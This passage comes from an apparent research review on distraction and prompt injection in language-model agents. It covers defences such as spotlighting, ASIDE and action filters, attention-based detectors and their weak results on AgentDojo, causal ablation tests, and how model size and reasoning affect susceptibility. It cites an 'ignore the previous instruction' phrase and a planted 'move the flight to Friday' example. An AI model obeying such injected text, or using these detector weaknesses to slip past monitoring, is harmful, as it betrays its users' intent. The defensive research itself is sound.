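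ASIDE makes this testable. It takes the list of numbers that first represents each data token, groups them into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). A word in an email then enters the network in a different form from the same word in the user's instructions. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected commands the form reserved for instructions, the model carried them out almost twice as often as before. The words were identical, so style cannot explain the increase.

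The experiment shows that a model's information about the source can change its behaviour independently of style. It does not show why ordinary models obey injections, because this model had learned to use the signal. The most plausible view combines the two accounts. Training teaches models to infer the source from style, and an attacker can exploit that habit.

A model that correctly perceives the source of an injection may still obey it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which an agent had met an injection and a probe had detected this in its hidden states. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to protect against it. Better perception of roles would not fix this failure of judgement or control.

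### Marking the source of text

If models misjudge where text comes from, one remedy is to make the source more obvious. In spotlighting, developers mark outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an email contest whose organisers put the emails between delimiters with random endings and replaced the spaces with a random string.

Lighter marking requires few resources. *RAISED* (2026) notes that delimiters require no training, while another defence, repeating the user's task after every tool response, lengthens the input each time. Heavier marking can interfere with an agent's work. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) used only delimiters because marking every token or encoding the text would have stopped the agent from properly reading and editing its own files.

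According to *PARSE* (2026), spotlighting also gives the model no useful signal when injected text imitates the document around it, though it works against obvious injections. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves more generally that, as long as different texts remain different after marking, some possible model would respond to the marked text exactly as it would to the original. Spotlighting therefore protects a model only to the extent that the model ignores marked commands.

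### Separating instructions from data

ASIDE builds the distinction into the network, where the text of a web page cannot imitate it. Zverev and colleagues compared it with ordinary models that they had fine-tuned on the same data, with special tokens marking the instructions and the data. These are average rates of attack success over six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Test | Special tokens only | ASIDE |
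|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45.0% | 36.0% |

The models stayed about as useful as before, although Mistral 7B scored lower on one of two measures of usefulness. The gains were uneven, and for Llama 2 7B, unfamiliar attacks succeeded slightly more often with ASIDE than without it.

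The method requires fine-tuning and software that knows in advance which text is data. Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges, but a booking agent may take dozens of steps and write notes to itself. Ye suspects that the hard part of such methods is getting models to use the extra information. Wang and colleagues propose a different signal in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They change the position numbers that a model receives with its tokens to make the boundary between roles clearer.

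None of these results guarantees safety against an attacker who adapts. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed set of attacks. They recommend several layers of defence, including some outside the model.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A defence outside the model can work whether salience, goals or a mistaken role misled the agent. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes two such defences. Fides labels information as public or confidential and as trusted or untrusted, and checks the labels before the agent sends anything out. Task Shield scores how much each proposed action contributes to the user's task and blocks any that score below a threshold.

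For the flight booking, a rule could require the travel date to come from the traveller's own message. The ticket could then stay the same even if the remark about Friday completely fooled the agent.

It is difficult to block harmful actions without blocking useful ones. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against attacks they had optimised to get through, using personal-assistant, customer-service and command-line tasks. The defences included CaMeL and DRIFT, which control the system around the model. None consistently combined strong security with strong task performance.

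Part of the problem is that an agent often has to act on information from sources it should not obey. Wang and colleagues ask what the owner of each piece of text has the authority to decide. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications in a CV but may not instruct the recruiter's agent to hire them. An airline may set the fare or announce that it has cancelled the 9:40 flight, and the agent should believe it, but the traveller still decides whether to fly on Friday instead.

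## Do attention weights show what distracted a model?

When a distractor diverts a model, attention weights may shift towards it before the wrong action, and several researchers have used such shifts to detect prompt injection. But an attention weight measures only how much of a token's value a head mixes in, not what the value contains or whether later layers use it. A shift can therefore accompany a distracted action without causing it.

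### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, studied the last token of the input, because the start of a model's answer depends most directly on it. For each attention head, they added up the weights from that token to the user's instruction. When the material after the instruction contained an injected command, some heads moved weight from the instruction to the command, which they call the distraction effect. Types of attack that succeeded more often also took more weight away from the instruction.

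To find the heads that show the effect clearly, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences, and made an attacked copy of each by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction. They keep a head if

*μ*(normal) − *μ*(attacked) > *k* · (*σ*(normal) + *σ*(attacked))

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction, and *k* is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.60 of its attention on normal text and 0.20 on attacked text, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The difference of 0.40 exceeds 4 × 0.07 = 0.28, so the head qualifies. In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3% of heads did.

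The detector averages over these heads to get a focus score, and flags an input if the score is low. The paper defines the score as the attention to the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the released code uses a ratio instead. For one head, it is

*FS* = *A*(*I*) / (*A*(*I*) + *A*(*D*))

where *A*(*I*) is the total weight on the instruction and *A*(*D*) the total weight on the data. On two collections of mostly short prompts, the detector scored 0.97 to 1.00 for five small models. These scores are AUROC values, the measure that Gupta and Tembey used, in which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

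### Why a long page can look like an attack

Attention weights are scaled to sum to one, so enough harmless text can also take weight from the instruction. Suppose the traveller's request has 20 tokens and that, before scaling, a head gives a weight of 20 to each of them, 1 to each ordinary token on the airline's page, and 20 to each token in an injected command.

| Page content | Raw weight on request | Raw weight on page | Focus score |
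|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 100 ordinary tokens and a 15-token injection | 400 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 400 ordinary tokens | 400 | 400 | 0.50 |

A detector that flagged scores below 0.6 would catch the injection, but it would also flag a harmless timetable four times as long as the first page.

Real heads may give ordinary tokens much less weight than this. When Hung and colleagues gave Llama 3 longer and longer data, the focus score fell only slightly. But *AttnTrace* (2025), a study of tracing injected text, reports that the detector's best threshold changes with input length.

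Kawasaki and Lee tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for jobs such as banking and office messaging, and some tool results contain planted instructions. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. These inputs were much longer than the short prompts, and for Llama 3 8B the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. The detector did much better than guessing only on Gemma 2 9B, where its AUROC was 0.83. The AUROC was 0.59 for Mistral 7B, 0.53 for Llama 3 8B, 0.50 for Phi-3 mini and 0.39 for Qwen2 1.5B.

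They then replaced the average over selected heads with a linear classifier that uses every head. Apart from a small correction for stability, it gives each head the weight

*w* = (*μ*(attacked) − *μ*(clean)) / (*σ*²(attacked) + *σ*²(clean))

where *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of that head's focus score. It adds up the weighted scores, and a high total indicates an attack. Attention Tracker uses only heads whose focus on the instruction drops under attack, whereas this classifier can also use heads whose focus rises. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

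| Training data | Test data | Attention Tracker | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Short prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic sentences | AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Three other attack benchmarks | AgentDojo | 0.53–0.62 | 0.62–0.65 |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention weights contain information about attacks on agents, since the classifier reached 0.94 when trained on similar cases. But the pattern it learned from other benchmarks helped little on AgentDojo. In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads had positive classifier weights on AgentDojo, meaning they attended more to the instruction during an attack. These heads accounted for 27% of the classifier's total squared weight, compared with less than 4% on any other benchmark. The idea that an attack draws attention away from the instruction therefore fits some kinds of input much better than others.

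Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples to divide between training and testing, because longer inputs did not fit in memory. The 95% interval around the 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00. About a quarter of the heads in Qwen2 did not reliably keep the same sign when the training data were resampled.

### Detecting attacks that succeed

A detector can also look worse than it is if the evaluation doesn't separate attacks that work from attacks that the model ignores. Gupta and Tembey's comparison did separate them. Its attention-based detector, Attention Tracker, scored 0.95 on the Qwen model and 0.89 on the Gemma model for successful attacks, the best of the five methods on both, but only 0.69 and 0.64 for failed ones. Kawasaki and Lee labelled inputs only by whether they contained an attack, so ignored attacks may explain part of the low scores on AgentDojo.

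Gupta and Tembey put every input into the same template, which clearly separates the task from the outside content. Agents' inputs are usually messier. Even with the template, the result is only a correlation. Attention to the command might make the model obey it, or an earlier layer might already have classified the command as something to obey, with that classification affecting both the attention weights and the answer. In the second case, the role account could be correct and the shift in attention would be a by-product.

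### Blocking attention to a distractor

Researchers can test whether attention to certain tokens matters by preventing a head from attending to them and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. This is a form of ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what depends on it.

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried blocking attention to injected text in 28 AgentDojo runs where that text had hijacked an agent running Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking it in the middle layers (31 to 47) reversed the outcome in 9 runs, compared with 4 for a set of earlier layers and 3 for a set of later ones. A difference of five or six runs could be chance, especially because Chen and colleagues tested the middle layers on the same cases that had led them to focus on those layers.

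They also changed the attention scores by fixed amounts. Subtracting 1 from the scores of the injected text cuts its raw weight by 63%, but this reversed only 1 of the 28 runs. Subtracting 10 divides the raw weight by about 22,000, which is nearly the same as blocking the text, and this reversed 10 runs. Adding 1 changed the outcome in 5 of 32 failed attacks, and adding 10 changed it in 15. Boosting an equally long harmless passage by the same amount would show how much of this effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

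These are the most direct tests so far of whether attention causes a hijacked agent's actions. They suggest that attention contributes, but they don't show that the size of the shift matters much. An agent may fail to follow a command simply because it can't read the command in the layers where it would normally use it.

### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

An injected command suggests a particular wrong action, but text unrelated to the task can also make a model's answers worse. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens inside the network. They gave models short prompts such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without irrelevant text in front, such as "Computers are useful." They then measured the logit of the right answer, the raw score the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities.

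A short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in four of the five models and raised it by about 0.5 in Qwen2.5 7B. A paragraph of around 100 tokens lowered it in all five. These were base models, which have had no training as assistants. Four had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth was the smaller and much older GPT-2 XL.

In experiments by Kukreja and colleagues, irrelevant text reduced support for the right answer even though the heads best suited to finding that answer gave the text little attention. These heads, which the researchers call relational readers, are in the middle layers and respond to the relation in the question. They gave the answer 19–27% of their attention when the added text stated it in a matching sentence, but gave unrelated text only about 1%.

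The damage still passed through the middle layers. In four of the models, with Qwen again the exception, replacing the outputs of all the attention heads there with outputs from a run without the irrelevant text restored 41–90% of the lost logit. But preventing the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text from the final position raised the logit by at most 0.17. Most of the damage seems to have reached these heads indirectly, through other tokens or earlier layers.

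### Intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues then looked for individual heads that attend to irrelevant text and also give the right answer less support. They gave each head the score

*s* = average of *a* · max(0, *c*(without) − *c*(with))

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *c* is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, measured with and without that text. A head that gives the text 0.3 of its attention, and whose contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when the text is added, scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

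These heads pick up words from the distractor, but in Llama 3.1 8B none of the top 20 is among those that Niu and colleagues linked to contextual entrainment. This is weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

An intrusion head's output is a sum of contributions from different tokens, so Kukreja and colleagues could work out why the right answer lost support. The irrelevant text made distractor words more likely but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, which lost support because the question's tokens contributed less. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' total contribution to the right answer fell by 2.95, and the irrelevant text directly accounted for only 0.04 of that.

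So "Computers" does not directly push "Berlin" down. The drop may come partly from competition for attention weight, which Wang, Yao and colleagues suggested as an explanation for the effect of irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Much of the loss remained when neutral filler of the same length replaced the irrelevant text, which fits that explanation and counts against conspicuous content as the main cause.

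### Masking ten heads

If intrusion heads cause much of the accuracy loss, stopping them from attending to the distracting context should reduce it. Kukreja and colleagues used the factual prompts to select about ten heads per model, leaving out heads that also retrieve useful evidence. They masked the selected heads' attention to the context on two sets of mathematics problems and two question-answering benchmarks. The mask affected roughly 1% of each model's heads and recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. On one of the mathematics sets, irrelevant sentences lowered Llama's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and the mask raised it to 59%.

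This is good evidence that these heads matter on tasks other than the one used to find them. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that retrieve evidence, recovered only 31%, so the benefit depends on which heads are masked. On the original factual prompts, masking a related set of 20 heads made the right answer more likely in three models, made it slightly less likely in Llama when the irrelevant text was long, and had no clear effect in Qwen.

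Masking a token removes its contribution and also strengthens the others, because the softmax gives its weight to the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, "9:40", "hotel" and "Friday" had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we mask "hotel", the other two weights rise to 0.88 and 0.12. The agent might then choose the right flight because the hotel deal is gone or because the request has become stronger. Kukreja and colleagues tested the two effects separately on the factual prompts. Removing the irrelevant text's contribution did most to reduce support for distractor words, while strengthening the other contributions increased the heads' direct support for the right answer.

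They also ran an oracle test, which uses information a deployed model would not have. At each step, they replaced the model's entire hidden state at the final position with the state from a run without the distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average, and on one benchmark the repaired models did better than they had without distractors.

The figure is weaker support for the proposed mechanism than it sounds, because the hidden state was replaced very late. In Llama, this happened at layer 30 of 32, where the state nearly determines the next word, so pasting in a state that already leads to the right answer will usually produce that answer. The test shows that almost all of the damage is present in the final position's state by that point, but not how it got there or how much of it came through attention.

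### Recognising an attack and acting on it

Replacement is more informative when researchers try it at every layer. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a model playing a customer-service agent while users told it to abandon that role. When the model was about to comply with the users, they replaced its hidden state at the last prompt token with the average state from cases in which it had resisted.

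A signal can be easy to read in layers where changing it has almost no effect on behaviour. In Qwen3 4B, a probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but replacing the state had little effect until layer 19 of 36. At layer 24, replacing it stopped the model from complying about 90% of the time, far more often than random changes of the same size did.

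Replacing only the attention output at layer 24 stopped the model from complying in 21% of cases. Most of the relevant information had already arrived from earlier layers, so the attention weights in the most influential layer would show little about where it came from. These attacks came from the user. When Wen and colleagues put them in retrieved documents instead, their replacement worked no better than a random change, even at its most effective layer.

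Changing how a model represents the text of tool results can be effective against attacks in them, without directly changing the attention weights. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a fixed direction from the hidden state of every token in a tool result. Across five models, this cut the share of compromised AgentDojo runs from 10–49% to 0.6–8%. It was less reliable against attacks that changed a detail in an otherwise legitimate action, as the remark about Friday would change the date of a booking; these attacks failed in 13 of 18 cases.

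### Attending to one word and writing another

The same attention weights can carry different content if the values change. Ou (2026) gives an example in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, where "injection" means adding numbers to a model's hidden states while it reads the prompt. This involves no planted text, and someone who controls only a web page couldn't do it.

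Ou used a standard test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Models normally complete it with "Mary", using a few attention heads that attend to her name and copy it to the output. Ou added numbers taken from a version of the sentence about Alice. The heads still gave "Mary" at least as much attention as before, but they now wrote "Alice" into the network. Someone looking only at the attention weights would have expected the model to output "Mary".

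A second experiment shows that how much attention matters can depend on the model's state. Ou asked models for a haiku about one topic while altering their hidden states to favour another. One model gave the requested topic two to three times its usual attention but wrote about the inserted one. Blocking the attention to the requested topic made no difference. When the hidden states were not altered, the same block made the model miss the topic every time, whereas blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere did no harm.

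These edits show that the most attended word need not be the one that determines the answer. Because the edits are artificial, they don't measure how often attention and output diverge when a pop-up distracts an agent.

### Testing whether a shift in attention causes a distracted action

A correlation between attention and behaviour is enough to build a detector, as long as it holds for the inputs the detector will be used on. It can't show that the attention came before the behaviour or affected it. Ablation can show that a model needed information from the blocked tokens, but it also shifts weight to other tokens and may push the model into a state it would never normally reach. Replacement can show that some part of the network carries the difference between two behaviours, but if that part is an entire hidden state, it includes much more than attention.

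The missing experiment would change only the attention weights. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, describes a suitable technique. It recalculates one head's attention scores for a picture as if the model had been given a different picture, while leaving the head's values and all other heads unchanged. The study selects heads on one set of examples and tests them on another.

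The same technique could be used with the muted and bright pop-ups proposed earlier for the airline's page. The two have the same size, position and wording, so their image patches line up. Suppose a screenshot agent books the flight when the pop-up is muted and clicks on the hotel deal when it is bright. Experimenters could then run each page again with one part taken from the other:

| Page shown | Weights from | Values from | Result if the shift in weights is the cause |
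|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Muted | Bright | Books the flight |
| Muted | Bright | Muted | Clicks on the hotel deal |
| Bright | Bright | Muted | Clicks on the hotel deal |
| Muted | Muted | Bright | Books the flight |

If the agent's choice followed the weights in all four runs, the shift in attention would be causing the distracted click. If the choice followed the values, the agent would be reacting to the colour itself, perhaps because orange buttons often completed a purchase in its training data. If neither swap changed the choice, the cause would probably be in other heads or outside attention.

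Transplanted weights come from a real run, so they avoid the extreme changes that Chen and colleagues needed. As controls, the experimenters would still have to make equally large changes in randomly chosen heads and shift the same amount of weight to a harmless part of the page, because either change might distract the agent simply by disturbing it. The experimenters should also measure what the agent clicks, since a small change in a word's logit may never affect an action.

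A positive result would show that brightness distracts this agent through its attention weights. The same method could test the goal account by replacing the bright and muted pop-ups with a related and an unrelated offer, and the role account by replacing them with the same request in the traveller's voice and in an advertiser's. The two texts in each pair would need the same number of tokens so that the weights line up.

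## Do larger models and longer reasoning resist distraction better?

If distraction is a kind of incompetence, it should decrease as models improve, but greater ability could also make some distractors more effective. A weak model might not recognise "Change the departure to Friday" as a request, whereas a stronger one would, and might carry it out.

Researchers have tested this by varying a model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and how much reasoning it writes before answering.

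### Harmless remarks in documents

The strongest evidence that greater size can make models more distractible comes from DistractionIF, Su and colleagues' benchmark of texts with stray directives. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts and included three harmless remarks in each, drawn from more than 40 types.

In one item, the model must extract names, places, times and events from an email about a server failure. Below the incident log, colleagues ask each other, not the model, for lines of at most 15 characters on mobile screens, Python code that follows a style guide, and a numbered list in the weekly report.

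GPT-4o judges each answer on five criteria: whether it does the task, whether it ignores each of the three remarks, and whether its format is right. An answer passes only if it meets all five, which magnifies small differences between models. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 66% of items, while one that did so 82% of the time would pass 37%.

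Su and colleagues used three prompt formats: the task and text in one message, the text first and the task in a later message, or the task in the system prompt and the text in the user's message. Without reasoning, the average pass rate of the Qwen3 models fell from 65.97% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion, and it fell in all three formats.

Reasoning lowered the scores of the dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and raised those of the mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The dense models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the three mixture-of-experts models had 30, 80 and 235 billion. The 32-billion dense model and the 30-billion mixture are almost the same size, so total size alone doesn't explain the difference. But Su and colleagues had no dense models as large as the biggest mixtures, and acknowledge that they cannot separate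 the effect of model type from that of size.

The 235-billion-parameter model also complicates the headline result, because it uses only about 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the largest dense model. Although neither resisted every remark, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open models, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to bring lower scores.

### Does the scoring favour models that copy?

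Small models might do well on DistractionIF because they reproduce text literally. A model that copied the whole text would fail most items, since they involve translating, extracting or classifying, but the scoring may still favour models that do the minimum.

A numbered list is an ordinary way to present the names and dates from the email. A model that tends to use numbered lists would fail the criterion about the weekly report even if the colleague's comment had not influenced it. Some remarks could also request what a good response would do anyway. One type asks for code that follows the Python style guide, which a strong model writing Python would probably follow without the remark.

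Su and colleagues checked all the criteria by hand and corrected about 2% of the items. They also audited 200 of GPT-4o's judgements for each of several models and found few errors. Neither check measures how often a model would have used a numbered list without being asked. Running the same texts without the remarks would measure this. Until someone does that, part of the decline with size could come from larger models having stronger habits of formatting and editing.

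The result still counts against a pure salience account. Most of the remarks are quiet asides in the style of the surrounding text, and salience doesn't explain why larger models would be more susceptible to them. But one story contains a line in capital letters that announces a critical failure and orders a reset. Separate scores for loud and quiet remarks would make the case stronger.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) placed instruction-like passages in material that models used to answer questions. Qwen3-32B complied nearly 100% of the time however the instruction was presented. Llama 3.1 8B complied 55.8% of the time when the instruction was a single line and 87.7% when it was a full paragraph. Presentation may affect larger models less because they recognise an instruction in any form, but these two models also come from different developers.

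### How likely a model finds the wrong answer

To explain the decline, Su and colleagues measured how plausible each model found correct and distracted answers. They used perplexity, which for an answer of *N* tokens is

*PPL* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | everything before it))

A lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The distracted answers came from 131 items on which Qwen3-235B had failed completely, and the correct answers came mainly from Gemini 3 Pro.

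| Qwen3 model | Correct answers | Distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Every model assigned lower probability to the distracted answers on average, but the gap was much smaller in the larger models. Su and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the two kinds of behaviour weakens as models get larger.

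A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the trend. Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted answers, and the larger Qwen models probably write more like it than the smaller ones do, so they might assign higher probability to anything it wrote, distracted or not. Correct answers from Qwen3-235B would have been a useful control.

### Training the decline away

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new items in the single-message format. They used group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer's reward was the share of the five criteria it met.

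| Prompt format | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Text first, task later | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

A larger model can learn to ignore stray remarks. Training raised the larger model's average pass rate from 59% to 69%, a little above that of the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model. The largest gain, 15.5 percentage points, was in a format that the training did not include. Scores on two general tests of instruction following also rose slightly, so the model had not simply become less willing to follow instructions.

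The same procedure generated the training and test items, so the model may have learned some conventions of the benchmark, such as avoiding numbered lists. The training result also casts doubt on the perplexity explanation. The ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, far below the 0.6-billion-parameter model's 2.24, yet the trained model scored higher on average.

### Copying words from the context

Models can be distracted even by text that doesn't sound like an instruction. They tend to favour words merely because those words appeared in the input, a tendency called contextual entrainment. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how this tendency changes with model size in two older families of base models.

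They put different kinds of text before factual questions and measured how much each text raised the logit of a distracting word it contained, such as "Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million and 13 billion parameters. The lead is the right answer's logit minus the distracting word's logit when the text is present.

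| Text before the question | Boost, 111M | Boost, 13B | Lead, 111M | Lead, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Unrelated: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

The boost roughly follows a power law, *E*(*N*) = *a* · *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *b* was −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words, so doubling a model's size cut the boost from a false statement by about 20% and increased the boost from a random word by about 16%. In the Pythia models, the boost also fell with size for false statements and rose for random words.

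The more accurate division here is between distractors that relate to the question and those that don't. Kukreja and colleagues divide them into meaningful and meaningless, but "Dolphins are mammals" is meaningful even though it is unrelated to the question.

They conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant words, but the last two columns show that the right answer's lead grew with model size for every kind of text. With a random word in front, the right answer is about 250 times as likely as that word in the smaller model (a lead of 5.54) and about 3,800 times as likely in the larger one (a lead of 8.24). The larger model gives "Telescope" a bigger boost but is less likely to choose it over "Berlin".

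### A second study of entrainment and size

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* measured the tendency to repeat a whole sentence rather than a single word. It compared sizes across 20 newer models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one test, an opinion about immigrants preceded a question about the importance of family. The average log-probability of each word in that kind of opinion rose by 3.91 in Qwen3 0.6B, making each word about 50 times as likely, and by 3.35 in Qwen3 32B, making each word about 29 times as likely.

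In both studies, true statements related to the question distracted larger models somewhat less than smaller models. Related but false statements distracted larger models much less in the first study but slightly more in the second.

The measures may explain part of this. A large model assigns a low probability to a false sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" when unprompted, so that probability has more room to rise. The starting point also matters in the first study, where about a third of the fall in the boost from false statements arises because the largest model already gave the wrong answer a higher logit without any context.

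The studies may also disagree about how model size changes the effect of unrelated text. Unrelated facts influenced larger models more in the first study. In the second, the opinion about immigrants influenced larger models less, even though it didn't answer the question about family. But both sentences in the second study were survey opinions, so they had more in common than the first study's topics of dolphins and capital cities.

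Context can also influence an answer without being copied. In the second study, the survey opinion made other opinions more likely too, including ones not in the prompt, and this effect grew with model size. Larger models seem to repeat the context less and pick up more of its topic and style. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to act as an assistant, helped on factual questions. Added statements lowered accuracy by 14 to 32 percentage points on average in three base models, and by 5 to 15 in their tuned versions.

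### Conflicts in pictures

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink, and name the ink colour. In the flanker task, they identify a central symbol, such as an arrow, surrounded by symbols that correspond to a different answer. This conflict makes people slower and less accurate in both tasks.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on such tasks and on photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket marked "skateboard". "Computation" here means the number of parameters, not the length of the reasoning.

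On the simpler tasks, average accuracy was 85% when the signals agreed and 57% when they conflicted, but the largest models did about equally well in both cases. On harder versions with two conflicts at once, small models scored at chance whether or not the signals agreed. Large models scored above chance when the signals agreed and below it when they conflicted.

Scoring below chance means the misleading signal was steering the answers. These models understood enough of the picture for the conflict to affect them, but not enough to resolve it. Wang and colleagues compare them to people who must answer too quickly. A model that does badly under distraction may be more capable than one that guesses, which is a reason to measure accuracy without the distractor as well.

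Simple Stroop tasks are no longer difficult for the larger models. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL scored 100% at both 32 and 72 billion parameters. Smaller models usually handled a conflict better right after another conflict, as people do. Hu notes that this may be because the first conflict made the instructions clearer.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones without any added distractor. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models on ordinary benchmarks, comparing each with others from the same family. The smaller model had a clear advantage in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. On a jigsaw task, for example, Qwen3-VL 4B beat the 32B version by 22 percentage points. A decline with size therefore does not by itself show that distractors are responsible.

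### When reasoning takes up the distractor

Reasoning gives a model more chances both to notice that a detail is irrelevant and to use it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant information to 506 pictures without changing the right answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.6%, while the reasoning version's fell from 85.0% to 81.0%. Five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost between 8.1 and 12.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the original.

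Blur, noise and similar damage to the same pictures did not produce this difference, so the reasoning models were not generally more fragile. They also tended to mention the added information when they went wrong. Qwen3-VL's reasoning version mentioned it in 68% of wrong answers and 32% of correct ones. However, the reasoning models were trained differently, so longer reasoning may not be the cause.

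*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) compared each model's shorter and longer answers to simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics or code. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer, and Claude Opus 4 also got worse. *Lost in the Noise* reports a similar pattern across its benchmarks. But R1's drop did not appear when the experimenters controlled the amount of reasoning. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused.

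Irrelevant material can shorten reasoning as well as lengthen it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote significantly less when a problem came with unrelated context than when it came alone. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on a four-step deduction among as many as 128 irrelevant rules. Most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and neither size nor training in reasoning reliably predicted which models would become less accurate with more.

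### Sorting the results by distractor

| Distractor | Models compared | Greater size | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray instructions in a document | Qwen3, 0.6B to 235B | Lower pass rates | Hurts dense models, helps mixture-of-experts models |
| False statements | Base models up to 13B; four newer families up to 72B | Less pull on the next word, slightly more towards repeating the sentence | Not tested |
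| Related true statements | The same | Less pull | Not tested |
| Unrelated words and facts | Base models up to 13B | More pull, but the right answer's lead also grows | Not tested |
| Irrelevant mathematics or code | DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4 | Not compared | Longer answers are less accurate, possibly because confusion lengthens them |
| Irrelevant logic rules | Open-weight models | No uniform effect | No uniform effect |
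| Conflicting words or symbols in pictures | 47 models | Helps with one conflict, can lower accuracy with two | Not tested |
| Irrelevant details in pictures | Mostly 7B and 8B models | Not compared | Reasoning versions lose more accuracy |

The benefit of model size differs most clearly between statements and instructions. Larger models have learned more facts, so they have better grounds for rejecting a false statement. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models changed fewer factual answers under misleading pressure. But factual knowledge is not enough for a model to determine whether a colleague's comment is meant for it. That requires identifying who is speaking and to whom, as described in the role account.

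On this reading, a larger booking agent is less likely to enter Rome as the destination but may be more likely to move the flight to Friday. The prediction about Friday is less certain, because it is based mainly on one model family and a benchmark without a control condition.

Reasoning should help when the model uses it to check whether information is relevant to the task, and hurt when the model tries to fit everything it has read into the answer. That would explain why reasoning can help some models and hurt others on the same items. The studies report how much models wrote and how often they mentioned a distractor, but these measures are not enough to test the idea.

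### The newest models

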